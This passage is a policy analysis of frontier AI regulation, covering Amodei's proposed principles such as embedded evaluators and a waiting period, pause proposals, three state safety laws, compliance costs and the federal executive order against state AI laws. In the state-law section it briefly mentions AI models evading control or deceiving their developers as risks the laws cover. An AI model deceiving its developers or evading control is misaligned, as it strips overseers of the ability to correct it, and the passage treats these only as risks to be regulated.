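The third principle is to embed evaluators in every frontier company, where they could see things that tests miss. They would have roughly the access of an employee, and would judge whether the company's safety practices were adequate and check that they worked as the company described. The evaluators could be government staff or come from licensed private organisations. Banks already have similar supervisors working on their premises. In the September version, evaluators could enter a company's offices, use its systems, read its internal risk assessments and publish their findings, with limited exceptions for confidentiality and security. The power to block would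 stay with the government.

The fourth principle is the wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a company could use a new frontier model to improve the capabilities of future ones. It would apply only to models with significantly greater capabilities, and a qualified agency could lengthen it substantially. If a company finished training such a model on 1 March and the wait were 60 days, its engineers could not use the model to design or write code for its successor until 30 April. The wait alone would not stop the company from selling the model, and narrow exceptions would probably allow the model to help with alignment and security. Amodei compares the wait to a control rod, which slows the chain reaction in a nuclear reactor without shutting it down.

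Lifland estimates, using his group's model, that a 60 to 90 day wait from January 2027 would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months, and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about three and a half to five months. These are medians with wide uncertainty, and they assume that the wait applies to every incremental improvement. If it applied only to "significantly" better models, a company might avoid it by improving in small steps. Even if the wait applied to every improvement, the estimated delays would be much shorter than the extra year or two that Amodei himself hoped for in September.

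Under the fifth principle, an agency would set capability thresholds and attach safety and security requirements to each one. It could block the training or deployment of any model that crossed a threshold without meeting those requirements. The government could therefore stop a model just because its developer's safeguards did not meet the requirements, without having to find that the model itself is too risky, as it must under the testing principle. Amodei suggests CAISSI, the Commerce Department's testing office, as the agency.

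Amodei prefers this approach to limiting the computing power that companies may spend on AI research, while Lifland prefers the limit. Officials can check computing power without settling how safe a model is, which is an advantage while experts disagree about safety. But a limit would slow careful companies as much as careless ones. Amodei's approach rewards better safeguards, if someone can tell which safeguards are better.

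According to InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026), Amodei also wants any federal law to be mainly a minimum standard, and he would hold companies liable for harm even when they had complied with it.

### Calls for a halt

Amodei rejects a pause as "both infeasible and undesirable". He argues that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, that the benefits are large, and that companies can build it safely. Casar replied on the evening Amodei's essay came out that "we must ban AI too powerful for humans to control", and that he and Sanders had a bill to do it. The ban would be permanent, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn*. Its permanence is the main difference from the position of Altman, who would let the limit rise as safety improved. A ban on superintelligence would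 not obviously affect today's products, but inspectors would need a definition they could apply before anyone had built a superintelligence.

Lifland would pause AI research and development as soon as possible, to gain time and show China that the United States was serious. He would then try very hard to negotiate an international slowdown. If China insisted on racing, he would have American companies resume as slowly as they could without losing the race.

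Lifland disagrees with Amodei mostly about how long it will take to make AI safe. If a year or two of extra work would be enough, the American lead over China might cover much of it, especially with stricter export controls. Lifland thinks that making the risk very small would take many years, far longer than any estimate of the lead, so he concludes that an agreement with China is probably necessary. Neither of them can prove his estimate. Mowshowitz, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, complains that Amodei asserts that AI can be built safely but doesn't explain why he believes it. This does seem to be the weakest part of the case against a pause.

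| Proposal | Who is covered | Duty | When it applies | Who enforces it | Can the government say no? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Employees' letter | Governments | Develop tools for pacing | Before any slowdown | Nobody | No |
| OpenAI memo | Frontier companies, by agreement | Respect capability limits and show safeguards | Before passing each threshold | Not specified | No |
| Hassabis's standards body | Developers of models that pass set benchmarks, from any country | Submit models for testing, and later pass the tests | Up to 30 days before release | Industry-funded body with government backing | Not directly, but the body could once passing is compulsory |
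| Amodei's five principles | Frontier companies | Assess risks, accept testers and evaluators, wait 60 to 90 days, meet safety thresholds | Training, internal use and release | Federal agency, helped by licensed organisations | Yes, at all three stages |
| Sanders–Casar bill | Developers of superintelligent AI | Do not build it | Development | Federal government | Yes, by a permanent ban |

### Why not rely on promises?

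The employees, Altman and Amodei all describe the same problem. Suppose that two companies would both prefer that each wait 90 days before using a new model for research. If only one waits, it falls behind. Neither can check what the other is doing, so both have reason to carry on, even if both sincerely want to wait. Altman and Brockman say that OpenAI often makes safety decisions without knowing whether its competitors follow comparable standards, and that halting its most capable models in September hurt its competitive position.

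Shared standards would help with this, but a company can abandon a standard it has adopted voluntarily. Amodei welcomed the White House's voluntary accord but argued that a single company breaking its commitments would be enough to endanger the public. This is plausible for the harms in question, since Hugging Face had no say in how OpenAI tested its models, and caution by every other developer would not have protected it.

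Some companies have nevertheless slowed down without a law. Anthropic postponed the main training run of its next model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks, to improve security and alignment. It also moved more than 100 employees from capabilities work to safety, according to La Nación's *Dario Amodei, de Anthropic, vuelve a proponer frenar el ritmo*, and will try out a 14-day wait before using a new model for research. These steps show that some restraint is possible despite competition. They also suggest that a company can do little on its own, since Amodei wants the law to require a wait four to six times as long. Lifland estimates that postponing the training run will delay dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, because the company's research continues in the meantime.

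A federal law would solve the problem among American companies but not between countries. Amodei proposes blocking exports of chips and chipmaking equipment to China and cutting off Chinese access to data centres abroad, to protect the American lead and the time it leaves for waiting.

### Who would check the companies?

Mowshowitz supports most of Amodei's principles but doubts that the first three would have much effect. The leading companies already test their models and publish risk reports, and he thinks a company could satisfy a reporting law without revealing much. He points out that Anthropic itself wrote one safety framework to comply with California's law and keeps a separate policy of its own. Amodei's plan does include a penalty, since the government could block a model, but it needs a standard for passing that companies can't dispute.

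Anthropic and OpenAI have already promised to admit the evaluators, which provides an early test of how such rules would work. Mowshowitz reports that neither company gives them the full access an employee has, partly because both have trade secrets to protect. He considers the arrangement good but less than the companies promised. If access is this awkward for two willing companies, a law would have to define it closely to get much out of an unwilling one.

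Mowshowitz also objects to Anthropic's larger strategy, which Amodei calls a "race to the top". Anthropic tries to build frontier AI carefully so that rivals copy its safety practices. Amodei concedes that being ahead also speeds up the whole field. Mowshowitz thinks the strategy isn't worth that acceleration, because he considers even Anthropic's standards badly inadequate.

The plan's opponents have a different reason for saying it is too close to the companies. Hot Air argues that the private organisations qualified to act as evaluators have financial and personal ties to Anthropic and its founders, and that Anthropic's associates would therefore be inspecting its competitors. The article infers control from those ties without showing that any evaluator has been lenient with Anthropic, but a licensing law would still need rules on conflicts of interest. Hassabis's standards body has a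 related weakness in its voluntary stage, because a company that disliked its findings could stop submitting models.

Amodei's proposal allows the government to employ evaluators directly, which would avoid most of this. The evaluators would need to understand frontier models well enough to challenge the people who built them, and people with that expertise are expensive to hire, especially for an office with a budget as small as CAISI's.

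## Do differing state laws burden AI developers as much as officials say?

Amodei's five principles would need an act of Congress, and Congress has passed no safety law for frontier AI. California, New York and Illinois have each passed one. These laws require much less than Amodei proposes, but the administration usually objects to the number of states writing rules. When Trump launched his action plan in July 2025, he called for "a single federal standard, not 50 different states regulating". Crenshaw and Richards (2025) quoted him approvingly for the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby. That December he signed an order against state AI laws and argued that complying with many of them threatened America's advantage over other countries, according to The Markup's *State AI regulation is in the crosshairs of Trump executive order* (2025).

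Officials call the result a patchwork. The argument behind the word has four premises:

1. States pass different laws about the same AI product.
2. Each difference adds to the work of complying.
3. Start-ups suffer most, because they can least afford the work.
4. The strictest state ends up setting the rule for the whole country.

These arguments are hard to make together. If the strictest state sets the rule for everyone, a company can do the work once, to that state's standard, and largely ignore the others. It has to repeat the work only where no single document or procedure can satisfy every state's requirements. Whether that happens depends on which laws are under discussion, and the ones that concern frontier models are few enough to read.

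### Three laws from one template

California enacted a frontier AI law on its second attempt. In 2024 its legislature passed a stricter bill, SB 1047, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it, as Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025) describes. A group of experts then wrote a report for the state that stressed transparency and reporting, and State Senator Scott Wiener amended his next bill, SB 53, to match, according to MultiState's *California's New AI Safety Bill Rises from the Ashes of SB 1047*. Newsom signed SB 53 in September 2025.

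New York's bill at first differed more from California's law, but later changes brought the two closer. In June 2025 the state's legislators were debating a version of the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act with third-party audits, a ban on releasing "unreasonably" risky models, and fines of 5 to 15% of a model's computing costs. In *Why New York's New AI Legislation Is Problematic*, written for the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, Rinehart (2025) criticised all three provisions. The final law contains none of them. An amendment also replaced New York's own definition of a large developer with one based on revenue. In *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*, Morrison Foerster expected this change to make it easier to comply in both states.

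Illinois followed in July 2026, when Governor JB Pritzker signed the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act. MeriTalk reported that the state House had approved it 110 to 0 and the Senate 52 to 5. The comparison below is based on the text of California's *SB 53* (2025), as reproduced by GovBuddy, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*.

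| | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier model | More than 10²⁶ training operations | Same | Same |
| Large frontier developer | More than $500 million revenue in the previous year | Same | Same |
| Start date | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027, but 1 January 2028 for the safety plan and audit |
| Published safety plan | Ten topics, reviewed yearly | Same ten, described "in detail" | Same ten |
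| Report of a critical safety incident | Within 15 days | Within 72 hours | Within 72 hours |
| Report if death or serious injury is imminent | Within 24 hours | Within 24 hours | Within 24 hours |
| Summary of risks from internal use | Every three months, or another agreed schedule | Same | Same |
| Registration and fees | None | Every two years, plus a share of the state's costs | Every year, plus a share of the state's costs |
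| Independent audit | None | None | Every year |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | Same as New York |

All three laws also define catastrophic risk in the same words, so a company can assess one set of dangers for all three states. The definition covers a single incident in which a frontier model materially contributes to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage. The harm must come from the model giving expert help with a weapon of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading control.

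New York and Illinois forbid large developers to operate a frontier model there without registering. Developers must provide their addresses, owners, contact details and whatever else the agency asks for. Neither law lets an agency reject a company because its model is unsafe, so registration is not a safety license. A company that fails to file faces a penalty of $1,000 a day.

Law firms describe the resulting set of state laws differently. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes a common model now shared by three states, and Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* (2026) calls it "essentially a national framework". *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) instead describes an "emerging patchwork". The table better supports the description of a common model, though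 the laws do differ.

### What a large developer would have to do

Suppose that in 2028, when every duty in the table applies, a company has customers in all three states and trains its models with 3 × 10²⁶ operations. It earned $2 billion in 2027. In 2028 it releases two new models and has one critical safety incident.

The company needs one safety plan. If it writes the plan in the detail that New York requires, the same web page will satisfy California and Illinois. It also needs a transparency report for each new model, and two reports will serve all three states as long as the risk summaries are machine-readable, which only Illinois requires. Sending four quarterly summaries of internal risk to three agencies makes twelve submissions, but the company can send each agency the same text.

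If a developer's staff learn of an incident on the morning of Wednesday 1 March, its reports are due in New York and Illinois by the morning of Saturday 4 March and in California by 16 March. Pozza, Scott and White, in *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, call New York's 72 hours a marked departure from California's rule, and the difference does matter to staff who have to work that weekend. But the developer meets every deadline if it sends a report to all four recipients by Saturday morning. Illinois accounts for two of the four because it requires a copy for its attorney general as well as its emergency agency.

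Such reports should be rare, because an incident counts only if it causes death, injury or catastrophic harm, or involves a model deceiving its developer in a way that materially raises catastrophic risk. An attack like the one on Hugging Face might well fall outside all three laws.

The Illinois audit is the one large addition, and Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) finds nothing like it in the other two states. Each year the company must hire an auditor with no financial ties to it, give the auditor access to its unredacted safety documents, and publish a redacted copy of the findings within 30 days of receiving them. The auditor judges whether the company substantially complied with Illinois's rules on safety plans and transparency, and assesses the company's internal controls in detail. Because those rules are nearly identical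 to California's, the same audit also checks compliance with most of California's requirements.

The duties therefore overlap heavily, and nothing in the three texts makes a company break one state's law to obey another's. Where the duties differ, one state requires more of the same thing or requires it sooner.

Some conflict could arise later if the federal government wrote its own rule. California and New York allow their agencies to accept compliance with an equivalent federal rule on incident reporting in place of the state requirement. Illinois would accept federal compliance in place of its whole act, but only if the federal rule also required independent audits. A federal reporting rule without audits could therefore simplify compliance in California and New York but not in Illinois. The state laws could also diverge over time, because New York's new AI office may add reporting requirements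 and California's Department of Technology must recommend each year whether to update the definitions in its state's law.

### What a start-up would have to do

A start-up with $20 million in revenue that builds a legal research tool on top of someone else's model would have no obligations under these three laws. California's legislators wrote that they wanted to avoid "burdening smaller companies behind the frontier", and the thresholds do that. Fine-tuning a large open-weight model should not change this in California or New York, where the definition depends on the computing power that the developer itself has used or intends to use. Illinois's wording is less clear.

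A start-up that trained its own model using more than 10²⁶ operations would have some duties even if its revenue were below $500 million. It would have to publish a short report with each model, including details such as its release date, languages and intended uses. It would also have to report critical incidents and avoid misleading statements about catastrophic risk, and in California and Illinois it could not punish safety staff for reporting dangers. But the civil penalties in the table apply only to large developers, so the smaller company's reporting duties are only weakly enforceable. A start-up that belongs to a bigger group has to count the whole group's revenue toward the $500 million.

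*America's AI regulatory patchwork is crushing startups and helping China* (2026), an opinion piece in Fortune, argues that big companies can treat differing state laws as a manageable cost, while for start-ups they are an "insurmountable barrier to entry". This is plainly wrong about the frontier laws, which exempt nearly all start-ups. *As the state AI patchwork grows in 2026* (2026), by the start-up lobby group Engine, makes the better argument that rules for the largest models still affect the companies that build on them. A developer could pass its costs on to those companies or withhold a model. But Engine gives no example of either, and the cost of the paperwork would be hard to notice when spread over a large developer's customers.

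Future changes to the thresholds are a greater cause for concern. California's legislature wrote in SB 53 that smaller companies' models may one day pose catastrophic risks too, and that further legislation may then be necessary.

### Where the thousand bills come from

Officials and lobbyists often support the patchwork argument by counting bills. According to MultiState's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Legislation*, state lawmakers introduced fewer than 200 AI bills in 2023, more than 600 in 2024 and about 1,200 in 2025. Engine counted more than 1,500 in the 2026 sessions.

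Most state AI bills fail, and very few of those that pass concern frontier models. Brennen (2026), in *Where State AI Legislation Stands Half Way Into 2026*, counted 159 state AI laws in 2025 and another 109 by 1 July 2026, for a total of 268. Including the Illinois act, which came five days later, three are full frontier safety laws, or about one in ninety. Connecticut has adopted only the whistleblower protections.

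The rest deal with how people use AI. Free State Foundation (2026) found 188 bills on deepfakes in 38 states by March. Other bills cover hiring, housing, elections and insurance. Brennen found that companion chatbots, which imitate a friend or partner, were the subject of 14 new laws in 2026, more than any other topic. Eight came from states under full Republican control and six from states under full Democratic control.

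The patchwork argument is much stronger for chatbot laws, which reach small companies and differ in kind as well as degree. Washington State requires companion chatbots to identify themselves as non-human and respond to users who mention self-harm. Oregon lets individuals sue. According to Engine, Tennessee has made it a serious crime to knowingly train an AI for everyday purposes such as chatting like a person or comforting a user, and its courts can order a company to shut down or retrain an offending model. A start-up could show different warnings in different states, but it could hardly afford to train a separate model for Tennessee. If any state's law ends up setting the rules nationwide, it is therefore more likely to be Tennessee's than Illinois's.

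Yet Trump's December order told officials to exempt state child-safety laws from the national law they were drafting to override state rules. Many chatbot laws aim to protect children, so the proposal would have left in place many of the laws for which the complaint about differing rules is most convincing.

### Estimates of the cost

Most of the figures in circulation are about other laws. Crenshaw and Richards warn that small businesses face compliance costs of nearly $16,000 a year, a figure that comes from California's privacy, cybersecurity and automated-decision rules. They reach their estimate of 92,000 lost jobs by extending to the whole country a projection about Colorado's 2024 law on algorithmic discrimination, which the state replaced with a lighter one before it took effect. The App Association (2025), a trade group, cites a finding that compliance makes up 17% of the cost of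 building a regulated AI system, but that finding comes from an EU-funded study unrelated to these state laws. The group's allies could fairly cite such numbers as a warning about broad AI regulation, but they are weak evidence of the burden SB 53 imposes.

Rinehart has made the most direct estimate of a frontier law's burden. He asked several leading language models to read the June 2025 version of the RAISE Act and estimate the hours a frontier company would need to comply. The estimates ranged from 1,070 to 2,810 hours in the first year and from 280 to 1,600 in each later year. He took the first-year figure to mean roughly one full-time employee.

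*How much might AI legislation cost in the US?* (Rinehart, 2025) compares the Commerce Department's estimate for the reporting rule it proposed under Biden's order with estimates from three chatbots. Officials expected the rule to take 5,000 hours a year across at most 15 companies, or 333 hours each, which business groups said was far too low. The chatbots' estimates were 280, 380 and 1,140 hours. Asking chatbots is an odd method, as Rinehart more or less admits, but the official one isn't much better. He cites a federal audit office's finding that agencies' paperwork estimates can be badly wrong in both directions.

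Even the highest estimate is small for the companies concerned. Rinehart quotes a market rate of $395 an hour for software engineers, several times the wages that officials usually assume. At that rate,

2,810 hours × $395 = about $1.1 million,

which is 0.22% of the revenue of a company that only just counts as large. If the company did all the work separately for each of the three states, which it would not need to do, the bill would come to $3.3 million, or about 0.7%. The version of the RAISE Act that Rinehart tested included audits, so his estimate may be closer to the cost of Illinois's law than of New York's final one. It counts only hours, and leaves out the auditor's bill, the state fees and any improvement in safety that a company makes because outsiders are watching. That last cost could be the largest, but it is the purpose of the laws, and a single federal law with the same requirements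 would impose it too.

When Amazon, Microsoft, OpenAI and others signed the European Union's voluntary code of practice for AI in 2025, New York State Senator Andrew Gounardes and Assemblymember Alex Bores argued that this proved such safeguards were feasible (*Sen. Gounardes and Asm. Bores*, New York State Senate, 2025). They were promoting a bill they had sponsored, but their point is fair, because the big developers were already publishing safety plans before any state required it.

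### Does the strictest state rule the country?

To some extent, a few states' laws affect how AI developers operate nationwide. A safety plan on a company's website is as visible in Texas as in California, and an Illinois auditor examines the company's conduct everywhere. According to Dougherty (2026), lawmakers estimate that the three states make up about 40% of the American AI market, so developers can't realistically leave them. Engine reports that OpenAI, which had opposed similar bills, endorsed the Illinois one as a kind of "reverse federalism", in which a few large states set a standard that everyone else follows.

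State officials don't deny this. Newsom described SB 53 as a blueprint for other states in the absence of a federal framework, as the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* notes. Apart from compliance costs, there is a democratic objection, since Texans did not elect the Illinois legislators who decided that OpenAI needs an auditor. How serious the objection is depends on what those legislators decided. Texans can now read some documents they could not read before, and they have lost no product as a result. The objection would be much more serious if Illinois had passed a licensing law and used it to hold up a model, because a company might then delay the release for everyone.

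### The states' reply

Pritzker responds to the demand for one national law by saying that Washington should pass it. "Congress and the president ought to be passing similar legislation", he told Capitol News Illinois and other reporters before signing, and he blamed special interests for their failure to do so. State officials also point out that they can act faster. California went from a veto to a signed law in about a year, and Congress passed no frontier safety law in that time.

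Officials from both parties object to federal interference. In November 2025, a bipartisan group of attorneys general from 35 states and the District of Columbia warned congressional leaders of "disastrous consequences" if AI went unregulated, according to Reuters' *Dozens of state attorneys general urge US Congress not to block AI* (2025). Forty attorneys general had signed a letter against a similar proposal that May, according to Kelley Drye's *State AGs Push Back (Again) Against Proposed State Law AI Ban*. Brennen found that about 61% of states under full Republican control had passed an AI law in the first half of 2026, compared with 69% of those under full Democratic control.

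State attorneys general have an interest in this debate, since preemption would take away some of their powers. Their examples, which the National Association of Attorneys General (2025) summarised, are mostly about scams, deepfakes and chatbots that harm children. These are good reasons to oppose a blanket ban on state AI laws, but they don't show that states should regulate frontier models. Both sides tend to argue about SB 53 with evidence about other AI issues.

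Phil Weiser, Colorado's Democratic attorney general, concedes more than most in *Attorney General Phil Weiser letter to Congress RE*. He acknowledges the concern that some state laws may impose undue burdens or hinder innovation, and writes that in most areas the best arrangement would be federal standards that displace state law and that state attorneys general can enforce. He objects to displacing state laws before those standards exist. For frontier models, that would mean giving up three largely compatible state laws with no federal standards to replace them until Congress acted.

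## Can the president override state AI laws without Congress?

In December 2025 Trump tried to displace state AI laws before any federal standard existed, which Weiser objects to. Kevin Moriarty (2026), in *The FTC Statement on AI Bias Lacks Conviction*, writes that the Senate voted 99 to 1 in July 2025 to drop a ten-year moratorium on enforcing state AI laws, and that a later attempt to put the moratorium in a defence bill also failed. So on 11 December Trump signed Executive Order 14365, directing federal agencies to use their existing powers against state laws.

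Unlike a federal statute, the order cannot cancel a state law by itself. When Congress deregulated the airlines, it barred states from regulating fares and routes. Mondaq's *Inside The DOJ's New AI Litigation Task Force* (2026) contrasts that with Trump's approach, which relies on lawsuits and the executive branch alone. Weiser told MS NOW, in *Justice Department launches “task force” to attack state regulation of AI*, that without Congress the president has "no free-standing authority" to challenge state AI laws or punish states for passing them. That goes a little too far, since the Justice Department can ask a court to strike down a state law if it can persuade the court that the law violates the Constitution.

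### What the order contains

Trump makes three complaints about state laws in the text printed in the Federal Register: they form a patchwork, they increasingly make companies "embed ideological bias" in their models, and some regulate beyond their state's borders. His only example of ideological bias is a Colorado law against algorithmic discrimination. He doesn't mention catastrophic risk or any of the laws that deal with it.

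| Section | Instruction | Deadline | Result by early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | Justice Department task force to challenge state laws | 10 January 2026 | Created on 9 January. The department has backed xAI in two lawsuits |
| 4 | Commerce Department list of "onerous" state laws | 11 March 2026 | Apparently not published |
| 5 | No leftover broadband money for states on the list, and possible conditions on other grants | 11 March 2026 for broadband | Notice in September without the AI condition, with further guidance to follow |
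| 6 | Federal Communications Commission (FCC) proceeding on a disclosure standard | 90 days after the list | No deadline until the list appears |
| 7 | FTC statement on when federal law displaces state laws about model outputs | 11 March 2026 | Proposed on 1 July, with no final version known |
| 8 | Proposal for a law that Congress could pass | None | Recommendations in March 2026 |

Much of the order depends on the Commerce list. The broadband condition applies to states on it, and the FCC's 90 days start when Commerce publishes it. In September the trade publication Broadband Breakfast reported that officials still had to specify which states would lose money because of their AI laws, which suggests that the list had not appeared six months after it was due.

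### Interstate commerce after the pork case

The Attorney General, then Pam Bondi, set up the task force with a memo to staff, which CBS News described in *DOJ creates task force to challenge state AI regulations*. It draws on the department's civil lawyers and the office that argues before the Supreme Court. (A task force that the department created in November does a different job. It coordinates criminal and civil enforcement involving AI, according to Dille (2026), in *Justice Department creates new task force to police AI misuse*.)

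Bondi's memo repeats the order's suggestion that state laws may conflict with existing federal regulations. But very few federal regulations cover AI models, partly because the administration doesn't want any.

The order's other named ground is interstate commerce. The Constitution gives Congress power over commerce among the states. From this, courts have inferred a doctrine called the dormant Commerce Clause, which bars states from discriminating against that commerce or burdening it too heavily, even where Congress has passed no law. The doctrine fits Trump's complaint about states that regulate beyond their borders.

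The Supreme Court made this argument much harder to win in *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023). California had banned the sale of pork from pigs whose mothers were kept in very small pens. Nearly all the pork eaten in California comes from other states, so most of the cost fell on farmers elsewhere. The pork producers argued that a state may not control farming outside its borders. The Court refused to adopt a general rule against state laws with large effects elsewhere, and said the main concern is whether a state favours its own businesses over outsiders. The Court let California's rule stand because it applied to Californian farmers too.

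A challenger can still rely on *Pike v. Bruce Church* (1970), under which a law fails if its burden on interstate commerce is clearly excessive compared with its local benefits. xAI, Musk's AI company, argued that Colorado's law would reach any system that affected even one Colorado resident, and that xAI might have to retrain its Grok model for the whole country. After the pork case, the retraining argument is stronger because it identifies a burden on interstate commerce, not just an effect outside Colorado.

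Neither argument works well against the frontier safety laws. California treats its own developers the same as outside developers, and it can hardly be protecting local firms from competition when OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are all based there. Its law doesn't require anyone to retrain a model. The paperwork would cost a large developer very little, according to Rinehart's estimates for New York's bill. Even a judge who thought the risk of catastrophe was very small might hesitate to call that burden clearly excessive.

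### The case against Colorado

The Colorado law that Trump named, SB 24-205, covered AI used in decisions such as hiring, lending and health care. It required developers to take reasonable care against algorithmic discrimination, including disparate impact, which means a worse outcome for a protected group even if nobody intended it. Companies using these systems had to assess their effects every year. xAI sued on 9 April 2026, before the law took effect. Besides its interstate commerce claim, xAI argued that the law violated free speech and equal protection, and that terms such as "reasonable care" were too vague, according to the National Law Review (2026).

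The Justice Department moved to join the case on 24 April, its first intervention in a challenge to state AI rules, according to *Justice Department joins xAI challenge to Colorado AI law* (Axios, 2026). It relied only on equal protection and left out the interstate commerce argument, perhaps because it entered the case under a section of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 that covers equal protection claims.

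The department's main claim was that Colorado was forcing companies to discriminate. Suppose an employer uses a model to choose ten people from a hundred applicants, and the model picks men at twice the rate of women. The developer could avoid liability by adjusting the scores until the rates matched. With only ten jobs, each additional woman chosen would replace a man. The department regards this adjustment as deliberate sex discrimination required by the state.

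This is a real problem for a law based only on the numbers. But the developer might instead find that the model was penalising employment gaps that had nothing to do with job performance. Removing that penalty would make the model fairer and more accurate. Federal employment law has also allowed disparate-impact claims since *Griggs v. Duke Power* (1971), and the Supreme Court has not held them unconstitutional. The department's other claim looks stronger. Colorado had exempted systems used to increase diversity or redress historical discrimination, and judges have been more suspicious of such exceptions since the Court's 2023 decision against race-conscious university admissions.

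No court ruled on these questions. Weiser, xAI and the Justice Department jointly asked for a pause because legislators were likely to change the law, according to Bloomberg Government's *Colorado AI Bias Law Paused as Musk’s xAI Seeks Injunction* (2026). A magistrate judge granted the pause on 27 April. In May Colorado replaced SB 24-205 with SB 26-189, which takes effect on 1 January 2027. The new law drops the duty of care and the impact assessments, and applies the state's existing discrimination law to automated decisions. Companies must tell people when they use an automated system for an important decision, and people who receive a bad outcome can correct their data and ask for a human to review the decision.

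Federal pressure probably helped end Colorado's original AI law, which already faced problems within the state. The law firm Arnold & Porter's *Colorado Narrows Its AI Law, but the FTC Says That's Not Enough* (2026) lists Trump's order and the lawsuit as part of the background to the change. But Governor Jared Polis had expressed reservations when he signed the original in 2024, as the National Law Review's *U.S. AI Law* (2026) notes. Colorado had already postponed the law once, and by October 2025, two months before Trump's order, Polis had convened the group that negotiated its replacement.

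The dispute may return because the US District Court for the District of Colorado (2026) allowed xAI to seek an injunction within 28 days after the state finishes writing rules under the old law or its replacement.

### Is a safety report compelled speech?

xAI's free speech argument was that Colorado would make it change what Grok says to fit the state's idea of fairness. Whether that is right depends on how people use the model. A chatbot's essay about affirmative action is a good deal more like speech than a score that a bank uses to refuse a loan. In comments to the FTC, the civil liberties group ACLU (2026) wrote that AI models serve many purposes, and that the First Amendment protects some of them and not others. Colorado's law was mostly about the loan.

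Trump also told the Commerce Department to list state laws that may compel companies to disclose information in violation of the First Amendment. This is the part of the order most relevant to frontier safety, because California's SB 53 mostly requires companies to publish and report information.

Courts usually allow a state to make businesses disclose plain facts about their products, but they are stricter when a state demands opinions on a disputed subject. In *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024), a federal appeals court ruled that California probably could not make social media companies report how they define and handle categories such as hate speech. A developer could argue that its assessment of catastrophic risk is also an opinion. California could reply that a safety plan describes a company's own procedures for a product it sells, and that the company chooses what the plan says. The developer's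 argument is probably the best constitutional argument against the frontier laws, but even if it succeeded, it might remove only the public risk assessments and leave duties such as incident reporting in place.

### The broadband money

In 2021 Congress created a $42.45 billion programme to bring fast internet access to places without it. The administration cut construction costs, and about $21 billion is left. The National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), part of the Commerce Department, decides how states may use it. Trump ordered that, "to the maximum extent allowed by Federal law", states with onerous AI laws get none of the "non-deployment" money, which is for purposes other than building networks.

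Federal law may give the president little power to withhold broadband money from states over their AI laws. In *South Dakota v. Dole* (1987), the Supreme Court let the federal government withhold some highway money from states with a drinking age below 21. Congress had written that condition into a statute, but it set no condition about AI laws for the broadband programme. When Trump tried in his first term to withhold grants from cities that limited their cooperation with immigration officers, a federal appeals court ruled in 2018 that he could not do so without authority from Congress.

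NTIA has some discretion over what states may buy with the money, and the order asserts that fragmented AI regulation threatens the programme's goals. NTIA already requires states to exempt participating internet providers from net neutrality laws, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Roth* (2026). But those laws regulate the internet service the programme pays for. A rule about how OpenAI reports a safety incident in Illinois is much harder to connect to the programme.

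The condition would also affect the wrong states. Illinois, which has the strictest frontier law, planned to spend most of its allocation of more than $1 billion on building networks, so it had comparatively little to lose. New Hampshire received $18.6 million for building and has nearly $200 million left, according to *Senators Press NTIA on BEAD Non-Deployment Funds* (Keith, 2026). It would risk losing about nine tenths of its money if it passed a law that Commerce objected to.

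So far officials have not applied such a condition. The guidance was due in March, then promised for June, then for the summer. A notice on 3 September allowed states to use some of the money for another round of building but left other uses and the AI condition for later, as Broadband Breakfast reported in *Some Remaining BEAD Funds to be Used on New Bidding Round* (2026). An NTIA spokesperson then indicated that the rest would wait until the agency knew how much the new round would cost, according to Broadband Breakfast's *FBA, Benton Pleased By New BEAD Round, Electric Co-ops Want ‘Course Correction’* (2026). On 30 September a group of senators from both parties was still asking for the guidance. The delay may have had some value as a threat, since a state waiting for money has a reason not to annoy the agency that controls it, but Illinois still signed its law in July.

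Trump also asked every agency whether it could attach similar conditions to its discretionary grants. A state that had already passed an offending law would have to promise not to enforce it while receiving the money. An agency that tried this would face the same objection, unless the statute authorizing the grant gave it more freedom to set conditions.

### Two commissions with doubtful authority

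The FCC can write rules only within the powers Congress gave it, which cover communication by wire and radio. Trump wants it to consider a national reporting and disclosure standard for AI models, which would replace conflicting state standards. AI models may reach their users over the internet, but the FCC does not regulate banks or newspapers for doing the same.

The FCC has lost a similar argument before. In 2017 it gave up most of its own regulation of internet providers and tried to stop states from regulating them. A federal appeals court ruled in *Mozilla v. FCC* (2019) that the commission cannot displace state rules where it has no authority to regulate. To write an AI disclosure standard, the FCC would have to find a statute that lets it regulate AI developers.

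The FTC has a better starting point because Section 5 of the FTC Act, which forbids deceptive business practices, plainly applies to AI companies. Ferguson's commission voted 2 to 0 to publish its proposed *Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy in Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) on 1 July, almost four months late. The statement argues that AI companies lead customers to expect accurate answers, so a company that secretly steers its model towards an ideological goal deceives them. A state law that required such steering would conflict with Section 5, and the FTC (2026) says federal law displaces state law to the extent of the conflict. It used Colorado as its example and said that even the state's replacement law "poses many of the same concerns".

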